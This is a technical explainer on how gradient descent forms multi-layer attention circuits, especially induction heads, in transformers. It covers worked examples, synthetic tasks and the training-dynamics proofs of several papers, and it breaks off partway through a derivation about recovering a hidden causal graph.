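# How Gradient Descent Builds Multi-Layer Attention Circuits

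## Attention heads, circuits and the tasks used to study them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols). When used as a language model, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its attention layers move information from one position in the sequence to another, and its feed-forward layers transform the information at each position separately. The network's weights usually start as small random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them over many thousands of steps. Each step computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

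Researchers have found circuits inside trained transformers. A circuit is a set of weights, in one or more layers, that together carry out one identifiable computation. A circuit can span layers, so that a component in a later layer is useless without the output of a component in an earlier one. Gradient descent produces these multi-layer circuits without anyone designing them, even though it adjusts each weight based only on that weight's own immediate effect on the loss. The theory of how this happens is based largely on small models trained on artificial tasks.

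### Attention heads and the residual stream

Each position i in the sequence has a vector xᵢ. At first xᵢ is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and each layer then adds its output to xᵢ. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another. The stream has hundreds or even tens of thousands of dimensions, whereas a single head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate directions without interfering with each other.

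An attention head gives each position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. It has four matrices, the query matrix Q, the key matrix K, the value matrix V and the output matrix O, and the first three turn the residual stream into queries, keys and values:

qᵢ = Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = K xⱼ,  vⱼ = V xⱼ

The score between positions i and j is the dot product sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so that no position can draw on its own future. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one:

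aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]  for j ≤ i

Finally, the head adds O(aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ) to the residual stream at position i. Position i "attends to" position j when aᵢⱼ is large. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and values and the output matrix O determine what information it moves. If all the scores are equal, as they nearly are in an untrained head, the head averages the value vectors from every position up to and including i, then applies O.

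Composition is a later head's use, in its queries, keys or values, of what an earlier head wrote. Suppose an earlier head has added rᵢ to the stream at each position i. The later head's score then splits into four parts:

Q(xᵢ + rᵢ) · K(xⱼ + rⱼ) = Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ + Qrᵢ · Kxⱼ + Qxᵢ · Krⱼ + Qrᵢ · Krⱼ

The first part would exist without the earlier head. The second is composition through queries, the third is composition through keys, and the fourth uses both. Composition through values changes what the later head moves, since V now also acts on rⱼ, but does not affect the scores. Elhage and colleagues treat this case separately because two successive weighted averages form another weighted average, which behaves like one additional "virtual" head. Composition through queries or keys does not reduce in this way, and it makes the later head's attention patterns depend on more than the two tokens it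 compares.

### An induction circuit worked by hand

The standard example of composition is the induction circuit. A previous-token head in the first layer copies the preceding token into each position's residual stream. An induction head in a later layer then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, in the sequence A B C A, with a start marker before it at position 0, the next token should be B if the sequence is repeating itself.

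| Position | In the stream before layer 1 | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker, position 0 | previous = start marker | the start marker itself |
| 1 | A, position 1 | previous = start marker | average over positions 0–1 |
| 2 | B, position 2 | previous = A | average over positions 0–2 |
| 3 | C, position 3 | previous = B | average over positions 0–3 |
| 4 | A, position 4 | previous = C | output = B |

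Each layer adds to what is already there, so after the last layer, position 4 holds its token A, its position, the preceding token C and the prediction B, each in its own set of directions.

The previous-token head attends based on position alone. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) write its combined query and key weights as a sum of products pₜpₜ₋₁ᵀ, where pₜ is the position vector for position t. When the position vectors are nearly orthogonal, this matrix gives a score of about one between a position and the one before it, and about zero between any other two. The head therefore attends to the previous position and copies the token there into directions that the original token embeddings do not use.

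In the second layer, the query at position 4 comes from that position's own token, A. The keys come from the "previous" entries, so the composition runs through the keys. From position 0 to position 4, these entries are start marker, start marker, A, B, C. Only position 2 matches the query. Position 1 holds A but does not match, because its key describes the token before it. The head then copies B, the token at position 2, into the directions from which the final layer reads the prediction.

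How close the output is to B depends on the size of the scores. If the match has score β and every other position has score 0, the weight on position 2 is exp(β) / [exp(β) + 4], which is 0.20 at β = 0, 0.65 at β = 2 and 0.97 at β = 5. Without the start marker, position 1 could attend only to itself and would record A as its own predecessor, which would create a second, false match. When there is no match, the table shows an average, but the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined in trained models attended to the start marker and added almost nothing.

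The circuit does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which was unlike anything in its training data, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also note that models with position vectors in the stream can build induction by a second method, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the final A and a later head uses that position plus one as its query.

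### The 2022 observations in language models

Theorists began to study induction heads because of the way they appear in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers throughout training. They classed a head as an induction head if, on repeated random sequences, it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output raised the probability of the token it attended to. They also tracked in-context learning, the use of information in the present sequence without any change to the weights, by measuring how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

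In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly in the same window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. The gap in loss between early and late tokens in the context rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of a loss in natural logarithms) to about 0.4 and stayed there. The loss curve also shows a bump at that point. One-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from longer contexts. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding position, which otherwise requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

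The evidence is best for small models. When the team removed induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, the team did no such removals and had only about 15 snapshots of training. They also raised the possibility that the window is instead when a model first becomes able to compose layers, with induction heads as one of several results.

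Later work has narrowed the claim. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite findings by Yin and Steinhardt that models rely on heads other than induction heads to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. In their own experiments, the number of updates before induction heads appear is close to e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62), where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, including model size does not improve the prediction. The formula is an empirical fit and does not explain how the weights develop into induction heads.

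### The tasks

It is hard to study how gradient descent builds a circuit using ordinary text, because many abilities improve at once. Theorists therefore use artificial tasks for which the required circuit is known beforehand. Most of these tasks require in-context learning, and in some it competes with in-weights learning, where the model answers from associations stored in its weights.

In associative recall, the model sees a list of pairs, then a query, and must give the query's partner. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use N item-label pairs made of fresh random vectors, so the model cannot memorise the pairs. Bietti and colleagues combine recall with memory. Most characters in their sequences follow a global bigram, a next-token rule taken from Shakespeare and fixed across all sequences, but the characters that follow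 a few triggers are chosen anew for each sequence. On those characters, a two-layer model reached over 99% accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones, compared with around 55% for a one-layer model.

In the in-context Markov chain task, each next token is drawn at random from a table of transition probabilities. Each sequence has its own table, and the network has to estimate the relevant row by counting. After A B A C A B A, an in-context bigram predictor counts only what has followed A and gives B a probability of two thirds and C one third. An in-context unigram predictor ignores order and gives A four sevenths, because A makes up four of the seven tokens. An in-context n-gram predictor counts what has followed the last n − 1 tokens. An induction head solves the bigram version if it spreads its attention evenly over every token that has followed the current token earlier in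 the sequence.

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) generalises the Markov chain task to a hidden causal graph. Each position has at most one parent earlier in the sequence, and its token depends on the parent's token through the transition table. The graph is the same in every sequence but the table changes, so the network must store the graph in its weights and estimate the table from context. If every position's parent is the position just before it, the task reduces to the Markov chain.

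In tree-structured data, a root symbol generates child symbols by fixed probabilistic rules, and these generate children of their own. The network receives only the bottom row and has to infer the root or a missing symbol in that row. This requires combining neighbouring symbols into groups, and those groups into larger groups.

A k-hop lookup is a chain of k retrievals, each of which uses the previous result as its query. Given the pairs C–D, A–B and B–C in that order, one hop from A gives B and three hops give D. Induction is a single hop. Aoyama and colleagues cite a proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that one attention layer cannot do even this unless its width grows exponentially.

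### What the proofs simplify

Even on tasks like these, a full transformer is too complicated to analyze exactly, so each proof uses a simplified model. One such model is the disentangled transformer, which appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. With one head per layer, the stream doubles in width at every layer, but each block of a weight matrix has a single meaning, such as comparing a token with the predecessor stored at another position. Nichani and colleagues show that this model is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer if the width is allowed to grow. The two can compute the same functions, but gradient descent may not take the same path in both.

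A merged key-query matrix replaces the product QᵀK with one trainable matrix, which makes the attention score linear in the weights. With separate matrices, the gradient for Q contains K as a factor and the gradient for K contains Q, so if both start at zero, neither changes during training. A merged matrix can move away from zero immediately. Many proofs simplify further by using a reduced model, in which most weights are fixed and only the few that the proof analyzes are trained.

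Two more simplifications concern training. The population loss is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample. Using it removes sampling noise and makes any symmetry in the data an exact symmetry of the gradient. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. It turns training into a differential equation that can be used to derive how long each part of a circuit takes to form, but it omits any effects that large steps have in practice.

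The most limiting simplification is staged training, in which the analyst trains one group of weights at a time while the others stay frozen. This reduces each stage to a problem about one layer. But the analyst chooses the order, and that order varies between papers. Nichani and colleagues train the first attention layer before the second, while the three-step theorem of Bietti and colleagues starts at the output and ends with the first layer. A staged proof therefore cannot establish which part forms first when everything trains together. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that freezing blocks of weights obscures effects that arise only when several heads and their values change jointly.

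### Where the first gradient comes from

One might expect a composed circuit to form in stages because its parts depend on one another. In the earlier example A B C A, if β is zero, the second layer does not yet compare tokens with predecessors, and position 4 gives every position a weight of one fifth, whatever the first layer has written into the keys. Improving the previous-token head would not change those weights, so the gradient that would train it through the keys is zero.

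Suppose instead that the first head is untrained and averages evenly. The "previous" entry at position 2 is then one third A, but the entry at position 1 is half A and the one at position 4 is two fifths A, so positions 1 and 4 both score higher than position 2, which holds B. Raising β from zero still increases the weight on position 2, at a rate of about 0.007 per unit of β. With a finished previous-token head, the rate would be 0.16, about twenty times higher.

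The output weights are a third dependency. Bietti and colleagues froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps and found that the query and key weights learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned to map tokens to predictions. When every useful gradient is very small, training sits on a plateau, where the loss hardly falls. This often happens near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

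Nichani and colleagues avoid this problem by initializing the second layer as a small multiple of the identity matrix. The layer therefore gives matching tokens slightly more weight from the start, and the gradient that reaches the first layer is proportional to that multiple. Muşat and colleagues start every weight at zero and train all of them together, so their model has no initial bias toward matching tokens. They trace the first usable gradient to the plain average that untrained attention returns. This average includes the correct label along with everything else in the context, so it is slightly predictive of that label.

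## How an induction circuit grows from near-zero weights

Once the output weights have learned something from this plain average, they create a gradient for the attention layers below. Bietti and colleagues worked this out in 2023 for matrices trained one at a time. Muşat and colleagues later found the same order of learning in a model whose layers all train together, and derived how long each part takes.

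### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors that returns one member of a pair when given the other. If eᵢ is the input vector for token i and uⱼ is the output vector for token j, such a matrix is a weighted sum of outer products:

W = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ uⱼeᵢᵀ

Each outer product uⱼeᵢᵀ turns eᵢ into uⱼ and any vector at right angles to eᵢ into zero. When the vectors are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), uⱼᵀWeᵢ equals cᵢⱼ, the strength of the stored pair. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthonormal. If each vector has d independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, its length is near one and its dot product with another such vector is around 1/√d in size, which is 0.09 for d = 128. Multiplying a token's vector by a fixed random matrix also produces a second, nearly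 orthogonal vector, which the first layer uses as its copy of that token.

Bietti and colleagues analyze a model in which the embeddings, the value matrices and the first layer's output matrix keep their random starting values, and both query matrices equal the identity. Training changes only the three remaining attention matrices, each of which has to store one set of pairs.

| Matrix | Pairs it must store | Effect |
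|---|---|---|
| First-layer key matrix K₁ | position t and position t − 1 | each position attends to the one before it |
| Second-layer key matrix K₂ | a token and the first layer's copy of that token | the query attends to the position whose predecessor matches it |
| Second-layer output matrix O₂ | a token's value vector and its output vector | the head predicts the token it attends to |

Gradient descent naturally produces matrices of this form. Suppose a matrix W maps an input x to a prediction of y, there are m equally likely answers, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. Starting from W = 0, one step of size η on the population loss gives

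W = (η/m) Σₖ uₖ (E[x | y = k] − E[x])ᵀ

Here E[x] is the average input, and E[x | y = k] is the average over cases where k is correct. For each answer k, the matrix stores whatever appears in the inputs more often than usual when k is correct. Anything equally common under every answer cancels. For example, if x is the vector of the correct token plus the vector of a random position, the irrelevant position cancels, and one step gives the correct token a score of about η/m with an error of order 1/m².

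### Three gradient steps, from the output down

Bietti and colleagues' theorem covers sequences of T tokens with a single trigger. The trigger appears once inside the sequence, followed by an output token, and again at the end, where the model has to predict that output token. All tokens come uniformly from a vocabulary of size m. All three matrices start at zero, which approximates a small random start. One gradient step each on O₂, K₂, and K₁, in that order, produces the pairs in the table, with errors that shrink as the vocabulary grows.

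While K₁ and K₂ are zero, the second layer averages all T tokens. The correct answer k is always in that average, whereas the other tokens are no more common than in any other sequence. The step on O₂ therefore links k's value vector to k's output vector with strength η/(mT), while wrong links have strength of order η/(m²T). The predictions are still close to chance because the average also includes the rest of the sequence.

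With these links in place, more attention to the output token's position would raise the probability of the correct answer, so K₂ now has a gradient. The untrained first layer averages evenly over the tokens so far, so the trigger makes up a larger share of the average at the output token, which comes right after it, than at later positions. On average, the gradient step on K₂ therefore strengthens the pairing between the trigger as a query and the first layer's copy of the trigger as a key. This pairing is still imprecise because every position from the trigger onward contains some of the trigger. The second layer attends to all of these positions, and its most likely prediction is the trigger itself.

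The step on K₁ removes that ambiguity. If the position that holds the answer attended more to its immediate predecessor, it would contain more of the trigger and score higher in the second layer. Averaged over sequences, the gradient pairs position t with position t − 1. The strength of this pairing is proportional to P(t − 1)/t, where P(t − 1) is the probability that the trigger first appears at t − 1. A large enough step then makes the softmax concentrate on the stored pairs.

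O₂, K₂ and K₁ have to be learned in this order because each gradient includes the strengths of the links learned earlier as factors. When all three are zero, only O₂ has a nonzero gradient. The gradient for K₂ is proportional to the strength of the links in O₂, and the gradient for K₁ is proportional to the product of the strengths in O₂ and K₂.

For the step on K₂, the proof further simplifies the model so that the keys contain only the first layer's output, and the queries and values contain only the original tokens and positions. For the step on K₁, it replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation. The argument for K₂ also compares a signal of order 1/T with an error of at most order T/m, so it guarantees the result only if m is much larger than T². Bietti and colleagues used 65 characters and sequences of 256 tokens in their experiments, far outside that range. They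 describe the error bound as crude, and their model did learn the task, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

Their freezing experiments are therefore better evidence for the order than the theorem is. The runs showed that O₂ must come first and that K₂ is easier to learn with K₁ frozen than K₁ is with K₂ frozen. Training the two together seemed to help both. K₁ learned the correct pairs for the first 64 positions much sooner than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to triggers usually first appearing early in the sequence, which fits the factor P(t − 1)/t.

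### Nineteen coordinates instead of thousands of weights

Muşat and colleagues train a two-layer disentangled transformer with merged key-query matrices on associative recall, using a squared-error loss and no separate training stages. Item i comes with a random position vector pᵢ, and its label comes with Mpᵢ, where M is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. The first layer can match each label to its item by learning M. The query has no position vector. The position vectors are new in every sequence, so the model cannot learn to attend to a fixed place.

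This model has 28,672 weights when its vectors have dimension 32. Muşat and colleagues prove that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the dimension of the vectors or the number of pairs. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero, that training uses the population loss, and that the data are isotropic. Data are isotropic here if their distribution stays the same when all the item and label vectors are rotated together, and also when all the position vectors are rotated together.

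The proof goes through training one step at a time. Zero weights lie in the subspace, so it is enough to show that a gradient step from inside the subspace stays inside. Suppose an orthogonal matrix E (a rotation or reflection) is applied to every item and label. Attention scores inside the subspace depend only on dot products, which E preserves. The prediction and target are both transformed by E, so the loss stays the same. If A is a block of the expected gradient that links item and label vectors to each other, the transformation turns it into EᵀAE. But the data distribution has not changed, so the expected gradient has not either, and A = EᵀAE for every E.

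This condition forces A to be a multiple of the identity. If E reverses the sign of one coordinate, each off-diagonal entry in that row and column of A must equal its own negative, so it is zero. If E swaps two coordinates, the two corresponding diagonal entries must be equal. A block that links position vectors to each other needs to stay unchanged only under rotations compatible with M, so it can be a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of M. A block that links items or labels to positions must be zero, because reversing the sign of all the position vectors and nothing else would reverse the block's sign.

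Each item-label block has one coordinate, and each position block has two. The first layer has one block of each kind, so it has 3 coordinates. In the second layer, the query and the key can each use either the original vectors or what the first layer retrieved, so there are four blocks of each kind and 12 coordinates. The output matrix has four item-label blocks, so it has 4 coordinates.

When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with ordinary random batches, the weights took the predicted form, and three of the 19 coordinates grew much larger than the rest:

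- α, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β, in the second layer, makes the query attend to the label whose retrieved item matches it.
- γ, in the output matrix, outputs the label that the second layer has retrieved.

Together, these three form an induction circuit. Training only them and holding the other 16 at zero gave almost the same loss curve, except that the loss dropped slightly earlier. The same pattern appeared in a standard attention-only transformer with separate query, key, value and output matrices, trained on a version of the task with 32 tokens. In each layer, the largest weights lay along one diagonal or the line just below it, corresponding to the previous position, the matching item and the retrieved label.

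### The equations for α, β and γ

To calculate how long the circuit takes to form, Muşat and colleagues train only α, β and γ, under gradient flow from zero. They assume orthonormal inputs, that the query always asks for the last of the N pairs, and that no position can attend to itself. The loss then depends on the three coordinates and N alone. Write

G = exp(α) + 2N − 2,  s = exp[β exp(α)/G],  R = s + 2N − 1

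The ratio exp(α)/G is the weight that the last label gives its own item in the first layer. Multiplying it by β gives the score of that label in the second layer, where its attention weight is s/R and every other position has weight 1/R. The loss is

L = γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/R² − 2γs/R + 1

and the three coordinates follow

dγ/dt = 2s/R − 2γ(s² + 2N − 1)/R²

dβ/dt = [2(2N − 1) s exp(α)/G] · [γ/R² − γ²(s − 1)/R³]

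dα/dt = [β(2N − 2)/G] · dβ/dt

At the start, α, β and γ are zero and s is one. The rate for β contains γ as a factor, and the rate for α contains both β and γ, so both rates are zero. Only γ, the output coordinate, can move, and its rate is 1/N. Once γ is positive, β starts to grow, and once β is positive, α does too.

Muşat and colleagues prove that for large N the coordinates reach ½ in the order γ, β, α. The time γ takes grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². This order depends on starting from zero. If β began above zero, α would have a gradient as soon as γ did. Nichani and colleagues start from small positive second-layer weights, which have this effect.

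The equations also explain why the loss falls so suddenly. While exp(α) is small compared with 2N, they reduce to approximately γ = 1 − exp(−t/N), α = β²/2 and dβ/dt = exp(β²/2)/(2N²). As β grows, α grows faster, which in turn makes β grow faster. For N = 100, the values are roughly as follows.

| Time | γ | β | α | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.996 |
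| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 17,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 24,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.994 |

At time 25,000 or so, the loss falls from 0.98 to about 0.01 in under 100 time units. During the long plateau before that, the gradient for β is very small, about 1/(2N²). The plateau is not a true saddle, because this gradient is always nonzero once γ is positive.

Muşat and colleagues' definition of emergence is generous. They count in-context learning as present once all three coordinates exceed ½, which here happens at about 17,000. At that point the correct label has an attention weight of 0.504%, compared with 0.5% for uniform attention, and the model is no more useful than before. In the approximate equations, the loss drops at about 2.5N², so the time of the drop also grows quadratically with context length. Emergence times in the team's experiments with the three-coordinate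 model also followed the quadratic curve, although these runs used a threshold of 0.1 for α and β.

Doubling the number of pairs in the context therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. This quadratic law describes the effect of distractors per query, so it does not apply directly to the context length of a language model. In associative recall, each sequence has one query, and more pairs only add distractors. In language modelling, the model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer sequence also provides more training signal and more repeated words. This difference could explain why, in the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, longer sequences lead to induction heads after fewer updates.

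### A theorem for a class of tasks

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the symmetry argument beyond associative recall to what they call block-list tasks, where the context is a list of short blocks of tokens and the model has to predict the next token of the last block. Associative recall is the case with blocks of two tokens. In-context n-gram prediction uses longer blocks, and a k-hop lookup follows a chain of two-token blocks. Tokens may also have fixed partners that the model can memorize, such as the surname that usually follows a first name.

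In this setting, an attention head can compare vectors in only a few basic ways. It can match a token to itself or to its fixed partner, and a position to itself or to one a few places earlier in the block. Heads in later layers can do this with the original vectors or with any output from earlier heads. Let 𝒮 be the set of models whose merged key-query matrices and output matrices are weighted sums of these basic operations. By the theorem, if a model is in 𝒮, its expected gradient is in 𝒮 too. Since adding two members of 𝒮 gives another member, a model that starts in 𝒮 stays there throughout training. In dynamical systems theory, such a set is an invariant manifold.

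The theorem has six assumptions, besides the use of the population loss:

- The token pairs are interchangeable, so relabelling tokens in a way that keeps partners together always gives another valid sequence.
- Each block has a random positional offset, as if irrelevant text of unknown length separated the blocks.
- Tokens without a partner receive new random embeddings in every sequence.
- Token and position embeddings are orthonormal.
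- Each head has a merged key-query matrix.
- The value and output matrices of each head are fixed, and different heads write to separate, mutually orthogonal subspaces.

The proof replaces the rotations used in the 2025 paper with relabellings of the tokens and shifts of the blocks. Neither changes any attention score. Relabelling the input relabels the output in the same way, so the loss stays the same and the expected gradient must have the same symmetry. Musat and colleagues also sketch how to extend the result to trainable value matrices, feed-forward layers and normalization.

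For a model with two layers, one head per layer and blocks of two tokens, 𝒮 has 28 dimensions. Four come from the first layer, one for each basic operation: same token, partner token, same position and previous position. The second layer adds 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, because each of the four operations can use either the original vectors or the first head's output for the query, and likewise for the key. The output matrix adds eight, because it can read from four places and return either the token there or that token's partner. The nine dimensions beyond the earlier 19 all come from the partner operation, with one in the first layer and four each in the second layer and the output. By the same counting, a third layer would bring the total to 100.

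During training, four of the 28 coordinates grew large. Three are α, β and γ again, and the fourth outputs a token's memorized partner and competes with the induction circuit. Projecting the weights back onto these four directions after every step barely changed how the model learned.

The theorem proves that 𝒮 is invariant, so a model that starts at zero, which is already in 𝒮, remains there. A model with random initial weights starts outside 𝒮, and trajectories that start near an invariant set can still move away from it. Musat and colleagues do not prove that training pulls a model towards 𝒮, but in their experiments the weights of randomly initialized models became more and more aligned with it. With three layers, 𝒮 contains several circuits that solve the task, and invariance does not determine which one forms.

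### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

The equations predict that the loss drops abruptly because each unfinished part of the circuit slows the learning of the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving the network some of the parts in finished form, using a technique they call clamping. From the first step of training, they fixed chosen activations to the values that a working circuit would produce and let the rest of the network learn.

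Their networks had two attention layers and received two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to take the answer from the context. During the plateau, its accuracy was about 50% because it divided its probability equally between the two labels in the context rather than among all five in the vocabulary. This matches the stage in Muşat and colleagues' equations when only γ has grown. The loss then dropped abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

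Singh and colleagues motivate the experiment with a toy model that has to learn three vectors a, b and c through their product:

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (aᵢ*bⱼ*cₖ* − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

where the starred values are the targets. If all three vectors start with a small size ε, the gradient for each one contains the other two as factors and is of order ε², so the loss stays on a plateau before it drops. Clamping c to its target raises the gradients for a and b to order ε, which shortens the plateau but does not remove it. With b and c both clamped, the equation for a is linear, and the loss decays exponentially from the start. A smooth exponential curve is therefore a sign that only one part is left to learn.

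They applied this test to a network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Any one of the eight could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | plateau and drop, much as before |
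| the whole previous-token head | matching and copying | a sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| copying | the previous-token head and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| the previous-token head and copying | matching | closer to exponential |
| the previous-token head and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the drop: the previous-token head, the match between query and key in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. These correspond closely to α, β and γ. Earlier explanations focused on the two attention steps and treated copying as easy. The experiments support the idea that the parts slow each other's formation, but they do not test the order in which the parts form. The toy model treats its three vectors alike, and all of its gradients vanish at zero,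 whereas γ in Muşat and colleagues' equations can change immediately. The judgement that a curve is exponential is also visual, and it is least certain for matching.

Clamping also showed why some data delay the circuit. Increasing the number of image classes or labels made the drop come later. With the other two parts clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels made copying much slower and had no effect on matching.

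## How the first layer recovers a hidden causal graph

In an induction circuit, the first-layer head has to attend from each position to the one just before it. In other data, the informative position may be three places back, or at a different distance for each position. Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent can find these positions whatever the pattern, as long as each token depends on at most one earlier token. Their proof also shows that the first layer's gradient measures how strongly the tokens at two positions depend on each other.

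### The task

Each sequence has T positions and its own transition table π, while the graph of parents stays fixed. Let p(i) be the parent of position i, and call a position without a parent a root. The entry π(c | b) is the probability that a position holds token c when its parent holds token b. The procedure for generating a sequence is as follows:

1. Draw a new table π from a fixed prior.
2. At each root, draw a token from μ, the stationary distribution of π, which gives the long-run token frequencies of a Markov chain with that table. At every other position, draw a token from the row of π for its parent's token.
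3. Draw the last token uniformly from the alphabet of m tokens. This token is the query, and the target is a draw from its row of π.

The network receives only the tokens and has to predict the target. If the odd positions are roots and each even position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence lists input-output pairs of a function that changes from sequence to sequence.

For example, suppose position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. In the sequence B A A C B A, the query is the final A. The earlier As are at positions 2 and 3, and their children hold C and B, so the natural estimate is a probability of one half each for B and C. An ordinary induction head would instead count the token right after each earlier A and give one half each to A and C.

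### The two-layer solution and the reduced model

The solution generalizes the induction circuit. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to every position whose copied token matches the query, and outputs the average of those positions' tokens. For each possible answer, this average gives the fraction of the query token's children that hold it.

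Roots have no parent to copy, so in this construction they average all the tokens so far. A root therefore matches the query only partly. When the second layer's scores are large, the full matches receive nearly all the attention. Without a start marker, position 1 can still produce a false match, but this has little effect in a long sequence.

Nichani and colleagues found this construction by examining trained weights. They jointly trained all the weights of a two-layer disentangled transformer, starting from zero, on sequences of length 20 with an alphabet of 10 tokens. In each of the three weight matrices, only one block grew large. The first-layer block that compares positions converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a one at each entry (i, p(i)) and zeros elsewhere. On 20 random graphs with an alphabet of three tokens, positions gave their parents an average attention weight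 of 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. An ordinary two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers learned roughly the same attention pattern, except that on a random graph, the graph's roots seemed to attend to the first token.

The reduced model trains only two matrices, W₁ and W₂. It fixes the output matrix and sets every other block to zero. W₁ has one entry for each pair of positions, and W₂ has one for each pair of tokens. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, 310 of the 5,700 entries are trainable.

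Let zᵢ be the token at position i, and let aᵢⱼ be the first-layer attention weights, which are the softmax of row i of W₁ over positions j ≤ i. The share of position i's attention that falls on token b is

rᵢ(b) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ 1[zⱼ = b]

where 1[·] is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If W₂ is β times the identity matrix and the query is b, the second layer gives position i a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(β rᵢ(b)). The predicted probability of c is the total weight on positions that hold c:

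f(c | b) = Σᵢ wᵢ 1[zᵢ = c]

### The training procedure and the theorem

Training starts with W₁ = 0, so that the first layer averages evenly, and W₂ = β₀I for a very small positive β₀. In the first stage, gradient descent on the population loss trains W₁ with W₂ frozen. In the second, it trains W₂ with W₁ frozen. The loss includes a small constant inside the logarithm because a token that never appears in the sequence would otherwise get probability zero and make the loss infinite.

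The theorem requires a constant δ > 0 for which the following conditions hold:

- Every transition probability is greater than δ/m.
- The parent's token is informative. The squared distances between the rows of π and μ add up to at least δ²/m.
- Relabelling the tokens does not change the prior.
- Averaged over the prior, every transition probability is 1/m.
- At least a fraction δ of positions have a parent.

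The sequence must also be long enough, measured by its effective length. The graph consists of one or more separate trees, and a leaf is a position without children. The effective length is

T_eff = T / (the largest number of leaves in any one tree)

T_eff roughly counts the independent samples of π that the sequence contains. A Markov chain has one leaf, so T_eff = T. If position 1 is the parent of almost every other position, T_eff is close to 1, and the sequence contains samples from only one row of π. In a single complete binary tree, about half the positions are leaves, so T_eff is about 2 at any length and the theorem does not apply.

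If T_eff is at least a certain polynomial in 1/δ and m, there are learning rates and stopping times for which the trained model satisfies

aᵢ,ₚ₍ᵢ₎ ≥ 1 − O(1/T) for every position i that has a parent

L − L* ≤ C log T / T_eff^(cδ)

Here L* is the lowest possible loss, the average entropy of the target given π. The constant c does not depend on δ or m, and C is polynomial in 1/δ and m. A second theorem covers transition tables unlike those in the prior.

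The first bound is much stronger than the second, and shows that the first layer recovers the whole graph almost exactly. In the proof, the exponent in the second bound is δ/24, and δ is always less than 1. Even without the logarithm, halving that bound would take sequences at least 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as long. The theorem therefore shows that the loss approaches its minimum as sequence length goes to infinity, but it barely constrains the loss at any realistic length.

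### The gradient as a measure of dependence

In the first stage, β₀ is so small that the second layer's softmax is almost linear:

wᵢ ≈ (1/T) [1 + β₀(rᵢ(b) − r̄(b))]

where r̄(b) is the average of rᵢ(b) over all positions. Substituting this into the prediction gives

f(c | b) ≈ μ̂(c) + (β₀/T) Σᵢ (1[zᵢ = c] − μ̂(c)) rᵢ(b)

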